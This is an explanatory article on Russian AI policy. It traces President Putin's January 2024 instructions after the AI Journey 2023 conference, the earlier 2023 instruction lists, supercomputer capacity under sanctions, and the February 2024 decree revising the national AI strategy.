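# Putin's instructions to the Russian government after the AI Journey 2023 conference

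## Presidential instructions and the November 2023 speech

In January 2024 the Kremlin published a list of President Vladimir Putin's instructions on artificial intelligence, following his speech of 24 November 2023 at AI Journey, a conference in Moscow. One instruction told the government to provide for the development of large generative models (models that produce text, images or other content) for key sectors of the economy, as TASS reported on 18 January in *Putin instructs to develop big generative AI models for economy*. The list matters because Russia steers AI largely through such documents. According to Russia's national AI portal, a government website, regulation in the field rests on "the instructions of the President".

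### What a list of instructions is

A list of instructions (*perechen porucheniy*) is a document in which the Russian president assigns tasks to named bodies, usually with a deadline and a responsible official for each. The Presidential Administration, his executive office, drafts the list, and the president approves it. The approved list then gets a number beginning with "Pr". Such lists can follow many kinds of occasion. The Kremlin's *Перечень поручений по реализации Послания Президента Федеральному Собранию* (2020) came nine days after the president's annual address to parliament, and each order in it has its own number, official, subject heading and deadline. The Kremlin's *Перечень поручений Президента Российской Федерации по результатам проверки исполнения законодательства* (2017), on burial services, followed a check by the Control Directorate, the Administration department that examines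 how officials carry out laws and presidential decisions.

A presidential instruction has less legal force than a decree. Article 90 of the constitution makes the president's decrees binding nationwide, provided they do not contradict federal law, but does not mention instructions. Instructions entered the constitution only in 2020, when amendments required the prime minister to organise the government's work in accordance with them. Bezrukov and Krysanov (2021), in *Institutionalization of the Instructions of the President of the Russian Federation*, trace how presidents have used instructions increasingly widely since 1993. They class them as non-normative acts, which direct particular officials rather than set general rules. An instruction therefore has little effect on a private company until the government turns it into a regulation, a budget line or a bill.

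In practice the distinction is less clear. *An Instruction of the President as a "Quasi-Source of Law"* (2026), a study of 9,657 individual instructions from 2011 to 2026 (roughly 600 a year), argues that they influence federal legislation through channels that the usual classification of legal sources misses. The president also has considerable freedom to choose between the forms. *Правовые формы управленческих решений Президента Российской Федерации по обеспечению государственного суверенитета* (2024), a Russian law article on his decisions about state sovereignty, concludes that, with some exceptions, the rules do not specify which legal form such decisions must take.

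The wording of the lists follows these limits. In the January 2023 list on AI, the Kremlin's *Перечень поручений по итогам конференции "Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта"* (2023), Putin tells ministries what to do but only "recommends" that the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, speed up a bill on anonymising personal data. He sets a deadline for that too, however, and names the speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, as responsible.

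The same list has two kinds of deadline. Some orders carry a *srok*, the date by which the addressee must complete the task. Others carry a date for a *doklad*, a report, which is often due again every year or six months. Anyone judging whether officials carried out an order needs to know which kind applies, since a report can arrive on time while the work is still unfinished.

Presidential Decree No. 352 of March 2011 governs how officials carry out the president's instructions, and regional governors have written their own rules under it. The Governor of Irkutsk Oblast's *О мерах по совершенствованию организации исполнения и контроля поручений и указаний Президента* (2022) requires the governor to appoint one official to carry out an order and another to monitor the work. Any plan that officials draw up must put most of the work into the first half of the time allowed. If the deadline is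 more than 30 days away, they write an interim report. If they expect problems, they must draft a letter before half the time has passed in which the governor asks the president for a new date and gives reasons. The final report to the president may be up to three pages long and must either contain the words "Instruction carried out" or explain the failure and give a new date. The region cannot close an order addressed directly to it until it hears from the Presidential Administration. The federal government has its own rules, but the important point is the division of roles between the body that carries out an instruction and the Administration, which signs off on it.

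On 21 July 2023, two days after a meeting at which Putin had pressed ministers on AI, the government set up an additional body, a headquarters to control how officials carry out presidential and government instructions on AI. *Operational headquarters*, a page of Russia's national AI portal, lists its members as the heads of digital transformation in federal bodies, along with people from business and academia. The headquarters coordinates the agencies, decides how to carry out the orders, and also checks whether they get done, roles that fit together a little awkwardly. According to the portal, it contributed to several achievements, including a first calculation of an "intellectual maturity index" and a national rating of universities by how well they train AI specialists. These are the government's own claims, and they mostly concern things produced on paper. In February 2026, Putin created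 a commission on AI directly under the president, as Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026) reported.

### AI Journey, Sberbank and the AI Alliance

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned, organises AI Journey. Putin regularly attends. He was there in 2022, according to HSE, a Moscow university whose researchers took part, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* covered his speech at the tenth-anniversary edition in 2025. The Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) describes how Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, accompanied him round an exhibition before the plenary session, where one stand demonstrated GigaChat, the bank's own language model.

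Gref has turned Sberbank, a staid former Soviet savings bank, into a technology group. He told Putin in June 2023 that the bank was earning around $3 billion a year from $1 billion of AI investments, according to *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. He also has a formal role in policymaking as co-chair of a subcommittee on AI with the economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, according to *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an economy ministry notice translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

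The AI Alliance is an association of companies developing AI, whose founders in 2019 included Sberbank and its main domestic rival in the field, Yandex. Although the Alliance is a private body, Putin gave it a role in five of the twelve items of the January 2023 list, mostly alongside the government, and named N. V. Maltseva as the person responsible on its side. Under one item, the Alliance was to propose further state support for AI projects and specialists, and ways of giving software developers access to anonymised personal data. Involving these companies was practical, as few others in Russia were building AI models, but it meant that some of the proposals reaching the president came from companies that stood to gain from the policy.

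The lists fall under the national AI strategy, a longer-term document that Putin approved by Decree No. 490 in October 2019. According to the summary accompanying CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*, the strategy sets goals for 2024 and 2030 intended to make Russia a leading AI power. The government approved the federal project "Artificial Intelligence" in 2021 to carry out the strategy, with 24.1 billion roubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources, according to *National strategy*, another page of Russia's national AI portal.

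### The lists of January and September 2023

At AI Journey in November 2022, Putin called for the "mass introduction" of AI in every sector of the economy, the social sphere and public administration by the end of the decade, as TASS's *Russia needs to mass implement AI in all areas this decade* reported. He approved the list numbered Pr-172 on 29 January 2023.

The instructions required the government to write AI into every national project by 1 September 2023, adopt a federal project on robotics by 1 July, and make the use of modern technology, including AI, a condition of federal subsidies by 15 April. The health ministry had until 1 July to build open datasets of anonymised patient records. The instructions also called for a ranking of universities by the quality of their AI teaching, measured mainly by graduates' pay in the first year after their studies. An instruction to redraft the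 national strategy led to the decree of February 2024.

Some of the instructions had visible results. The January list called for annual prizes for young scientists and engineers and for companies and regions that had put AI to use (item 2(в)). The national award "AI Leaders" cites that item as its basis. Digital Economy's *Национальная премия за вклад в развитие технологий искусственного интеллекта «Лидеры ИИ»* names the Alliance as co-organiser. A prize is easy to set up, but the instructions that were harder to carry out reappeared later.

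Putin met the government on 19 July 2023 to discuss AI in the economy, and on 7 September the Kremlin published the list that followed. Interfax's *Putin orders faster implementation of AI in state corporations, public entities* set out its orders:

| Addressee | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Government, state corporations and public entities | Adjust digital transformation strategies to bring in AI faster | 25 December 2023 |
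| Government | Speed up the rules that make recipients of federal subsidies use modern technology, including AI | 15 October 2023 |
| Government | Support AI research centres until 2030, with money from the federal budget every year | Report by 1 December 2023, then yearly |
| Government | Raise AI skills, with a compulsory "AI Systems" module in higher education and professional training, in phases from 2024 | Report by 1 March 2024 |
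| Government | Consider benefits for Russian makers of supercomputer parts, and grants to help scientists and smaller technology firms pay for supercomputer time | Report by 1 December 2023 |

The subsidy rules had been due in April. Now the government had until October, with an instruction to hurry.

In January Putin told the government to extend its support for research centres to 2030. The deadline for doing so was 1 March 2023, and Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin was responsible. By the July meeting there was agreement on the principle but apparently on little else. Interfax's *Putin orders increasing number of companies with state capital using AI* (2023) quotes Putin as saying that the legal, organisational and financial questions still needed attention and that the 2024–2026 budget had to include the money. The September version fixed this by specifying an annual allocation from the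 federal budget. The order was still addressed to the government, but it now required a first report by 1 December 2023 and another every year after.

The September order also required the centres to work on more efficient machine-learning algorithms and computation, including large language models and generative AI. The January list includes none of this and does not mention language models or supercomputers. AFP, in The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders State Support for AI as Race Heats Up* (2023), attributed the order to competition with the West after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the difference between the two texts supports that reading.

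Officials acted on the instruction. Reshetnikov told Putin that a contest for new university-based centres would be held by the end of 2023 and that six of them would work on AI for four years, according to ITMO, a St Petersburg university. The national AI portal later recorded that a "second wave" of centres, each focused on a particular industry, had been selected. The process took most of a year and involved two lists of instructions and a meeting with the president.

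Around New Year 2025, the Kremlin published another order to the government, telling it to help the regions use AI safely in public administration. *The President of Russia instructed to support regions* (www1.ru, 2025) gave Mishustin's reporting date as 15 May.

### The speech of 24 November 2023

Putin spoke at AI Journey 2023 for more than half an hour, and much of the foreign coverage led with his attack on Western AI. According to Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), he complained that some Western search engines and generative models ignore Russian culture because they work only from English-language data, and he called this "cancellation" and a form of xenophobia. Reuters summarized his message as a warning that the West must not gain a monopoly in AI. TASS's *West’s monopoly on AI 'dangerous'* quotes a narrower statement, in which he called the "monopolistic dominance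 of such foreign technology in Russia" unacceptable and dangerous. He was arguing for the use of domestic models in Russia more than commenting on the world market. He opposed bans, arguing that a banned technology would only develop elsewhere and leave Russia behind. He said Russia already had its own models, naming GigaChat and the image generator Kandinsky from Sberbank, and YandexGPT and Shedevrum from Yandex.

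Putin's firmest announcement was that he would "shortly" sign a decree approving a new edition of the AI strategy, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. Its leading aim would be to expand fundamental and applied research on generative AI and large language models. He also said the state could help fund this research if certain conditions were met. *Supercomputers, access to technology from the school bench* (www1.ru, 2023) reports that the leading companies would have to share the cost, test the results, and then build products able to compete with the best foreign models.

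Putin told the government and the Alliance's companies to increase the capacity of Russia's supercomputers by at least an order of magnitude, or tenfold. (Reuters wrote "orders of magnitude", which would mean a hundredfold or more, but Interfax and www1.ru both give the lower figure.) Interfax reported the target as an increase over current capacity, but Putin gave no figure for that capacity and no date for reaching the target. It was also unclear where the hardware would come from, because Western sanctions over the war in Ukraine were limiting Russia's high-tech imports.

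Putin asked the government, the Alliance and the Russian Academy of Sciences to propose a mechanism for giving Russian scientists access to existing and future supercomputers, with special benefits for students, including schoolchildren, who work on AI. He did not specify who would pay or how to divide the machine time.

Putin was more specific about training. He wanted more highly skilled developers and named six institutions that should concentrate on producing them, including Moscow State University, HSE and ITMO. The need was somewhat urgent because the war had driven many educated specialists abroad. He also asked the government and the Alliance to create an AI course, emphasising generative and language models, for the heads of large companies, government bodies and universities. They were to take it in the first quarter of 2024, which gave the organisers at most four months.

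Putin also asked the Duma, the lower house of parliament, to pass amendments to the law on experimental legal regimes as quickly as possible. The law lets companies test new technology under relaxed rules, and the government had already prepared the amendments. Putin said the changes would make the procedure almost twice as fast and increase liability for harm to people's health, life or property during the tests.

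## What the January 2024 list ordered

The Kremlin published the list on its website in January 2024. This section is based on news reports and a summary by ITMO, none of which gives the list's number, the date Putin approved it or the officials responsible for each order. ITMO's summary is undated, but it appears to describe the 2024 list because it mentions generative models and supercomputers, which the January 2023 list did not.

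TASS covered the list in its story on generative models and in a second one, TASS's *AI ethics issue to be in agenda of Russian presidency in BRICS* (2024). bne IntelliNews, a business news site, reported the orders on computing and data, and ITMO added the items that concern universities and research. Together they give this picture:

| Task | Addressee | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Provide for the development of large generative models for key sectors of the economy, with a mechanism for organisations in those sectors to use them | Government | No date in the reports |
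| Include support for such models in the federal project "Artificial Intelligence" | Government | Report by 1 July 2024 |
| Increase the computing power of supercomputers located in Russia and define specific parameters for the increase | Government | No date in the reports |
| Develop tools for making datasets out of state and municipal archives and library collections | Government | 1 March 2024 |
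| Put AI ethics, balanced regulation and scientific cooperation on the 2024 agenda of BRICS | Government and foreign ministry | 1 March 2024 |
| Support international discussion of AI and its ethics (a recommendation) | Sberbank, with the AI Alliance | No date in the reports |
| Support universities and provide extra budget funding for research on generative AI | Not clear from ITMO's summary | No date in the reports |

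Another of Putin's orders may also come from this list. According to Meduza's *Putin instructs government agencies to look into using AI to solve crimes* (2024), he told the Supreme Court, the Prosecutor General, the Investigative Committee and the interior and justice ministries to study whether AI could help investigate crimes and to present their findings by 1 July 2024. Meduza says the order was in a list on the Kremlin's website but does not identify the list. The order's subject and recipients have little in common with those of the other orders, so it could easily come from a different list.

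### Generative models for industry

In November Putin had talked mostly about supplying generative AI, through more research and products from leading companies that could compete with foreign ones. The January order focuses more on using the models in key sectors of the economy to raise labour productivity. TASS does not name the sectors or explain the "mechanism of practical implementation". It could have meant a subsidy for buyers, a shared service or some requirement. The earlier lists had already tried to attach a technology condition to federal subsidies.

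There was good reason to worry about users, because a better language model does little for an organisation without the staff to install it or the digital records to use with it. HSE's *Искусственный интеллект в России* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 to early 2024, describes demand for AI in Russia as fragmented and coming mainly from big business. It attributes this to the high price of AI systems, a shortage of staff and the fact that organisations in some sectors had not yet carried out basic digitisation. HSE's *Подготовка высококвалифицированных кадров в области искусственного интеллекта* (2024) cites a government-backed AI centre's finding that only a third of the organisations it surveyed in 2023 had the AI specialists they needed.

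The order on the federal project was narrower but probably mattered more, because the project came with funding. The government had to include support for generative models when drawing up the project. It had to report by 1 July, but no model had to exist by then.

Officials could fairly say that Russia already had some ability to build generative models. Yakov Partners' *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2023), a consultancy's report from the month after the speech, lists Russia among only about ten countries developing foundation generative models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. HSE, a state university, makes much the same case, citing models from Sberbank and Yandex. This is decent evidence that Russian companies could build such models, but weak evidence of how good the models were, since a country could be among the ten and still be far behind the top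 two. The best-known models all came from Sberbank and Yandex, which also owned most of the country's large computers.

### Archives, libraries and BRICS

The dataset order responds to Putin's complaint about models trained only on English-language data. Language models need very large amounts of text, and state archives and libraries hold a great deal of it in Russian, much of it presumably not online. bne IntelliNews expected the data to go to the supercomputers afterwards. The government had about six weeks from publication to develop the "tools", which is enough time to write a procedure for giving developers access but hardly enough to digitise a library.

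The January 2023 list also included a data order, but it covered only anonymised patient records and went to the health ministry. The 2024 order covers data held by state and municipal bodies, so the government would have to involve many institutions with no particular interest in AI.

The BRICS order used diplomacy to pursue another of Putin's complaints. AP reported him as saying in November that many systems built for the Western market reflect Western ethics and public policy to which Russia objects. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil, was a convenient forum because Russia chaired it in 2024 and the United States is not a member. As TASS quotes the order, the government and the foreign ministry had to get ethical standards, "balanced regulation" and scientific and technical cooperation onto the agenda of BRICS meetings by 1 March. This was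 easy to carry out, because the chair has a large say over the agenda and the order did not require members to agree on a standard.

The list recommended, but did not order, that Sberbank work with the Alliance to support international discussion of AI, including with participants from BRICS countries. ITMO later presented a Russian declaration on the ethics of generative AI as a result of the orders that followed the conference.

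### What happened to the tenfold target

The order on computing power departs most clearly from the speech, in which Putin had called for at least a tenfold increase. As quoted by bne IntelliNews, the order tells the government to "develop and implement a set of measures" to increase computing power, "defining specific parameters for increasing these capacities". It omits the tenfold figure and leaves the government to choose the numbers. The February decree on the national strategy supplied a figure a month later.

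The January 2024 instruction is softer than the speech but firmer than the September 2023 list. Interfax reported that the September list only required the government to "consider" creating conditions for supercomputer development, while the January list required implementation.

Leaving the parameters open also had some justification, because "tenfold" meant little without a baseline and a unit. The usual unit is the flop, one arithmetic operation per second, and a chip's score depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia's specifications for its A100, a GPU common in Russian machines at the time, list 19.5 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) for the high-precision work that traditional supercomputing needs and 312 teraflops, 16 times as many, for the low-precision work typical of AI training. A government could therefore report a tenfold increase without buying any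 chips if it measured its baseline at high precision and its result at low precision.

Supercomputer speeds are hard to compare when the precision of the arithmetic isn't stated. According to T-invariant's *Sunny Peak of Sparrow Hills* (2024), Moscow State University's rector, Viktor Sadovnichy, opened a new machine on 30 August 2023, gave its speed as 400 petaflops (400,000 teraflops) and suggested that it might be the second or third most powerful in the world. The university planned to use it for Russian language models similar to ChatGPT. Top500, the standard world ranking, uses a high-precision test. If the 400 petaflops refers to low-precision arithmetic, as such figures for AI machines usually do, the machine would rank much lower.

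Reports on the list do not mention the mechanism for giving scientists access to supercomputers, which Putin had asked for in November. They also do not mention the AI course for company and government heads or the amendments on experimental legal regimes. The list could still have included these items, since journalists pick out what interests them. The omission of the tenfold figure is better supported because the wording of that order is available.

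Universities badly needed the access order that Putin may have dropped. HSE surveyed Russian universities in 2023 and found every group short of digital resources, above all GPU computing power. The six institutions that trained the most AI specialists had an acceptable supply, largely because they rented cloud capacity. Universities in the next group had about half the GPUs they needed. Those just starting out in AI had so little equipment that they could hardly develop specialist programmes. Even at Moscow State University, a researcher whose laboratory worked on the older Lomonosov-2 told T-invariant that staff had learned about the new supercomputer from the news.

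### Russia's computers in early 2024

Russia had seven supercomputers in the June 2023 Top500 ranking, placing it twelfth in the world by number of machines, according to bne IntelliNews. The United States had 150, China 134, Germany 36 and Japan 33. bne IntelliNews described the June ranking as the latest available, but Top500 publishes every June and November, so a newer edition was already out.

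Companies owned six of the seven supercomputers. Yandex had three (Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov), Sberbank had two (Christofari and Christofari Neo) and the mobile operator MTS had one. Only Lomonosov, at Moscow State University, belonged outright to a state institution. The order covers supercomputers "located in the Russian Federation", including the companies' machines. The government could therefore meet a national target by encouraging Yandex and Sberbank to buy more hardware, but this would not help a physicist in Novosibirsk unless someone also arranged access.

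All these machines relied heavily on Nvidia chips. In September 2022 the United States restricted exports to Russia and China of several Nvidia and AMD GPUs, including the H100, Nvidia's newest model at the time. bne IntelliNews adds that every supercomputer then operating in Russia dated from before the invasion of Ukraine. The machine that Sadovnichy opened in August 2023 seems to be an exception, which suggests that some hardware was still reaching Russia or that the university already had some in stock. Either way, supplying one machine is different from supplying a national programme that needs tens of thousands of chips.

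The article also gives Chervonenkis, the largest Russian system, 1,592 "nodes" with A100 GPUs, but the number almost certainly refers to GPUs. A node is a server, and servers of this type usually hold eight GPUs, so 1,592 nodes would have 12,736 GPUs and a theoretical peak of about 248 petaflops in high-precision arithmetic. That would have put Chervonenkis among the ten fastest machines in the world. With 1,592 GPUs in 199 servers, the peak is about 31 petaflops, which fits the article's ranking of 27th in the world much better.

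### Ten supercomputers for $6 billion

The most concrete idea for expanding capacity came from Digital Economy, a quasi-governmental organisation. In late 2023 it said that Russia could build ten new supercomputers by 2030 with 10,000 to 15,000 GPUs, using the H100 as the reference chip. bne IntelliNews, drawing on the business newspaper Vedomosti, is inconsistent about the GPU figure, and at one point gives 15,000 as the total for all ten supercomputers.

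The price helps to settle the question. Maxim Koposov, the head of the technology firm Promobit, put the cost of the ten machines at $6 billion:

| Reading of the proposal | GPUs in all | Cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 15,000 in each machine | 100,000 to 150,000 | $40,000 to $60,000 |
| 10,000 to 15,000 across all ten | 10,000 to 15,000 | $400,000 to $600,000 |

An H100 sold for very roughly $30,000 at the time. At that price, the first row leaves a plausible margin for servers, networking, buildings and the extra cost of getting around sanctions, while the second makes no sense. Sergei Pimkov of Selectel, another Russian technology firm, was evidently also referring to the larger version, because he said a single cluster of 15,000 H100s would be one of the most productive in the world.

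On that reading, the proposal was enormous by Russian standards. According to the article, an H100 has a peak of 56 to 66 teraflops, so the ten machines together would have had a peak of 5.6 to 9.9 exaflops (an exaflop is a million teraflops). The article also puts the H100 at 1.66 times the speed of an A100 on average, which looks low, since the teraflop figures imply a ratio of about three. Even at 1.66, each machine would have been 10 to 16 times as powerful as Chervonenkis, Russia's best-ranked existing system.

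Koposov doubted that anyone could get the chips, because he thought it would be very hard to bring in so many without the manufacturer noticing. He argued that Russia would do better to spend the money on developing its own GPUs, at least partly with friendly countries. That would have taken many years. As far as the reports show, the list contains no order on chips.

### The money, and Dubow's criticism

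Prime Minister Mishustin had announced the previous autumn that the federal government would spend 5.2 billion roubles on AI in 2024, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI* (2023). That was about $57 million at the exchange rate of the time. The ten supercomputers would have cost more than 100 times as much, and over four-fifths of the value of the entire Russian AI market in 2022, which Mishustin put at almost 650 billion roubles. The state planned to spend more on quantum computing, for which Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko spoke of up to 41 billion roubles through 2026, though this included private money.

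The analyst Ben Dubow had made the financial argument against Putin's plans in December 2023, before the list came out. The Moscow Times' *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence for Dictators* (2024), a later web edition of his commentary, reduces the November speech to four points: supercomputer access, supercomputer capacity, AI teaching and state funding. Dubow accepts that each is necessary but calls all four together "wholly insufficient". He argues that Russia had a large budget deficit and a smaller economy than its rivals, and could not match their investment. He compares the 5.2 billion roubles with US government spending on AI in 2022, which was about fifty times as high.

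The comparison is fair between governments, but it leaves out the companies that were doing most of the AI work in Russia. Gref's figure of $1 billion for Sberbank's AI investments, if accurate, is about 17 times the federal allocation for 2024. Including private money still leaves Russia behind, because American companies were also spending far more than their government. But private spending does affect what to expect from the January orders. ITMO's summary mentions extra budget funding for generative AI research without giving a sum. Unless that sum was very large, the pace of Russian AI would depend mainly on how much Sberbank and Yandex chose to spend and which chips they could buy.

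## The February 2024 decree revising the national AI strategy

On 15 February 2024, four weeks after TASS reported on the January list, Putin signed Decree No. 124, which amended the national AI strategy of 2019. The revision did not begin with the list. The order to revise the strategy was a year older, and officials worked on the new text during 2023.

### Where the order came from

Putin ordered the revision in item 5 of Pr-172, a list of instructions he approved on 29 January 2023. According to the Kremlin's text, he gave the Presidential Administration until 1 June 2023 to prepare a draft decree amending the strategy, together with the government and with the help of the AI Alliance. He made Anton Vaino, who heads the Administration, and Prime Minister Mishustin responsible. Interfax's *Putin orders that measures be drafted to support AI projects* reported the order two days after he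 approved the list.

*Regulatory*, a page of Russia's national AI portal, repeats the order without a number or date, so it is easy to attribute to the wrong list. It is clearly the same order, because the instructions around it follow Pr-172 almost item by item, including the conferences on computing that Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, was to hold with Russian Railways.

News reports on the January 2024 list mention no order to revise the strategy. Such an order would have served little purpose, since Putin had already announced in November that he would sign the new edition "shortly".

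| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2023 | Putin approves Pr-172, with the order to draft amendments to the strategy |
| 1 June 2023 | Deadline for the draft |
| 21 July 2023 | The government sets up its AI headquarters, which helps to develop the new edition |
| 24 November 2023 | Putin announces the new edition at AI Journey |
| January 2024 | The Kremlin publishes the list that followed the conference |
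| 15 February 2024 | Putin signs Decree No. 124 |

The decree came eight and a half months after the June deadline, but that deadline applied only to the draft. The Administration may have delivered the draft on time and spent the remaining months on approvals and changes.

The content seems to have shifted. Item 5 asked for measures to spread AI throughout the economy and public administration and did not mention language models, but by November Putin was describing research on generative AI as the leading aim. Osadchuk (2025) writes in *Об основных направлениях развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* that Digital Economy's AI working group, which includes companies, universities and federal ministries, took an active part in the update during 2023. He works at Digital Economy, the organisation behind the proposal for ten supercomputers.

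The January 2024 list could still have affected the final details of the decree, as four weeks is long enough to change a paragraph or a date. But the list and the decree more likely came out of the same work, since the Presidential Administration drafts the president's lists and Putin had also put it in charge of the draft decree.

### What the decree amended

The 2019 document is a short decree, No. 490, with the strategy attached. In the decree, as CSET translates it, Putin ordered the government to approve a federal project on AI, report to him every year on the strategy's progress and provide money for it in the budgets for 2020 to 2030. The preamble in the original Russian text already listed research and better access to computing resources among the aims, so neither aim was new in 2024.

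Putin kept this structure but changed much of its content. TASS put the amendments and additions at around 40 pages. *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025), a law-journal article by three Sberbank employees, contains the most detailed comparison of the two editions. It lists eight new sections, on support for AI companies, research, skills, adoption, trustworthy AI, regulation, international cooperation and expert support for the strategy itself. The drafters also completely revised the account of AI progress in Russia and abroad, adding large language models and the results of Russian programmes from 2021 to 2023. Some of the new sections overlap with the 2019 edition, which already promised support for research and training.

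### The new definitions

Neznamov and colleagues count ten new definitions, including "large foundation models", "large generative models" and "trustworthy AI". DataGuidance's *Russia*, a notice from a legal information service, also lists "dataset", "artificial intelligence model" and "strong artificial intelligence".

According to Osadchuk, a large foundation model has at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and can perform many different tasks. A large generative model can interpret and create several kinds of data, such as text, images and video. Strong AI is a hypothetical system that could solve any task a human can and adapt to new conditions by itself. Osadchuk calls it an ideal that remains out of reach, but the strategy provides for creating the conditions for it.

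The billion-parameter threshold is low. OpenAI's GPT-2 had already passed it in 2019, and by 2024 hardly any serious language model fell below it. A low threshold suits a document that promises support, because a high one would have confined that support to Sberbank and Yandex. The definition of large generative models has a more immediate use, since officials writing subsidy rules or project plans to carry out the January orders could now cite a presidential text.

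### Sanctions and the changed market

The decree added an explanation of why the strategy needed changing. According to TASS, the new text attributes new challenges to the economic situation, "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" and other market changes in 2022 and 2023. The challenges include too little computing capacity, underdeveloped domestic AI products, and shortages of skilled people and innovative research. Another passage attributes restrictions on access to AI technology to "unfair competition" by unfriendly countries.

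This diagnosis is largely right about computing, since American export controls had cut Russia off from legal supplies of the best GPUs, but it explains the other shortages less well. Many specialists left because of the war, which the quoted passage refers to only as a change in the economic situation or the market. HSE lists restrictions on components, international cooperation and technology transfer among the obstacles to AI in Russia, but treats them as aggravating domestic problems that already held back demand, and new chips would not fix those problems.

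### Computing, domestic models and adoption

HSE describes the key tasks of the new edition as expanding computing capacity for AI, producing advanced technology and developing research teams, all of which should speed up adoption. The measures on computing work mainly through companies. Neznamov and colleagues mention guaranteed demand for cloud computing services and cheap loans for providers to buy equipment. Guaranteed demand presumably means that the state commits to buying computing time, which lowers the risk of investing in a data centre. Companies hold six of Russia's seven ranked supercomputers, so working through them was probably the quickest way to add capacity. Neither measure helps companies obtain GPUs that manufacturers are not allowed to sell to Russia.

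Cloud services could also help scientists and small developers if someone pays for their computing time. The September 2023 list included an instruction for the government to consider grants for this purpose. The published accounts of the decree do not describe such a grant, or the access mechanism that Putin requested in November.

The strategy provides for developing and adapting large language models, so a Russian team can build on an existing model instead of training one from scratch. It also provides for funding AI research, including interdisciplinary work. Osadchuk adds that the support covers new architectures for large models and new ways of building them. It also covers research that uses AI as a tool, such as models that speed up scientific calculations. Start-ups are to get help with exporting and raising investment.

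The most familiar measures are those on adoption, which require companies to introduce AI if they want subsidies and officials to write AI into all national projects and state programmes. Both come from the January 2023 list. Putin repeated the subsidy requirement that September, so this was at least its third appearance in 13 months. Including it in the strategy extends it to 2030, but the government still has to write the rules that would make subsidies depend on adopting AI.

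The decree also set 1 July 2024 as the deadline for including AI development in a larger state programme, as Werner reported in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (2024). That programme was the Data Economy national project. According to HSE, officials were forming it on Putin's instructions to replace the Digital Economy programme at the end of 2024. The federal AI project was part of the old programme, so it had to move to another one. The January list set the same 1 July deadline for the government to report on including generative models in the federal project, which is another sign that the same people coordinated the two documents.

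### The numerical targets

TASS reported three targets from the decree, each with a baseline for 2022:

| Measure | 2022 | 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual value of services for developing and operating AI | 12 billion roubles | At least 60 billion roubles | 5-fold, or about 22% a year |
| Annual number of university graduates specialising in AI | 3,000 | 15,500 | 5.2-fold, or about 23% a year |
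| Citizens' trust in AI technologies | 55% | At least 80% | 25 percentage points |

The first target must use a narrow measure. Mishustin had put the whole Russian AI market in 2022 at almost 650 billion roubles, more than 50 times the baseline in the decree. Gref's figure of $1 billion for Sberbank's AI investments also exceeds the 2030 target, which TASS converts to $656 million. The target seems to leave out most of what large companies spend on building AI for themselves. It could fairly measure whether an independent market for AI services is growing, but it is a poor guide to the size of Russian AI as a whole.

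Trust is an odd target for a government to set, since it depends on how well the products work and how pollsters word the question. Russia's national AI portal cites a survey in which 32% of Russians said they did not trust AI. Even if everyone else trusted it, the government would have to win over 12 of those 32 percentage points to reach 80%.

The decree is also often said to set a target of raising the total power of Russian supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop in 2030. TASS's summary does not include this target, so it is less certain than the three in the table. If the numbers are right, the increase would be 13.7-fold, or about 39% a year over eight years. That would be somewhat more than the "order of magnitude" in Putin's speech, and would supply the baseline and date that he left out.

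It would still matter whether officials count high-precision or low-precision arithmetic. The supposed baseline of 73 petaflops is a plausible high-precision total for a country whose largest ranked machine had a theoretical peak of roughly 30 petaflops. Moscow State University gave the speed of its new machine as 400 petaflops, probably at low precision. If officials counted it at that speed, it alone would provide two-fifths of the 2030 target. The ten supercomputers that Digital Economy proposed would have provided at least five times the target even at high precision.

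### The 11.2 trillion roubles

Carrying out the updated strategy is expected to have an economic effect of up to 11.2 trillion roubles, according to *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024), a notice from the Russian institute Институт развития информационного общества.

This figure is cumulative and predates both the January list and the decree. Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko's office announced it on 26 September 2023, the day Mishustin chaired a government session on AI. TASS's *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln due to massive introduction* reports that the office predicted additional GDP of 11.2 trillion roubles "total by 2030", assuming "maximum investments over 5 years". In May 2024 Chernyshenko also treated it as a running total, saying that the effect had already passed 1 trillion roubles and should exceed 11 trillion by 2030,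 according to TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*.

Russia's GDP in 2023 was very roughly 170 trillion roubles. An extra 11.2 trillion every year would be more than 6% of that, which would be extraordinary. If the 11.2 trillion is instead the total for the eight years from 2023 to 2030, it comes to 1.4 trillion a year, or less than 1%. That is much easier to believe, but hard to check, because it requires an estimate of what GDP would have been without AI.

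Later versions tend to drop the condition about maximum investment. Nuclear Engineering International, covering Putin's speech in 2025, presented the best-case forecast as a goal, writing that the strategy aimed at "exceeding RUB11,000bn" in Russia's GDP by 2030. The figure must refer to AI's contribution, as Russian GDP was already many times larger.

### How the January orders match the decree

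Most of the January 2024 orders have some counterpart in the revised strategy, but the decree is usually more general:

| Order in the January 2024 list | Counterpart in the revised strategy |
|---|---|
| Develop large generative models for key sectors | A definition of such models, support for developing and adapting language models, and wider adoption of AI |
| Include support for these models in the federal AI project | Include AI development in the larger state programme by 1 July 2024 |
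| Increase supercomputer capacity and define the parameters | Guaranteed demand for cloud services and cheap loans for equipment |
| Develop tools for making datasets from archives and libraries | A definition of "dataset" and better conditions for access to data |
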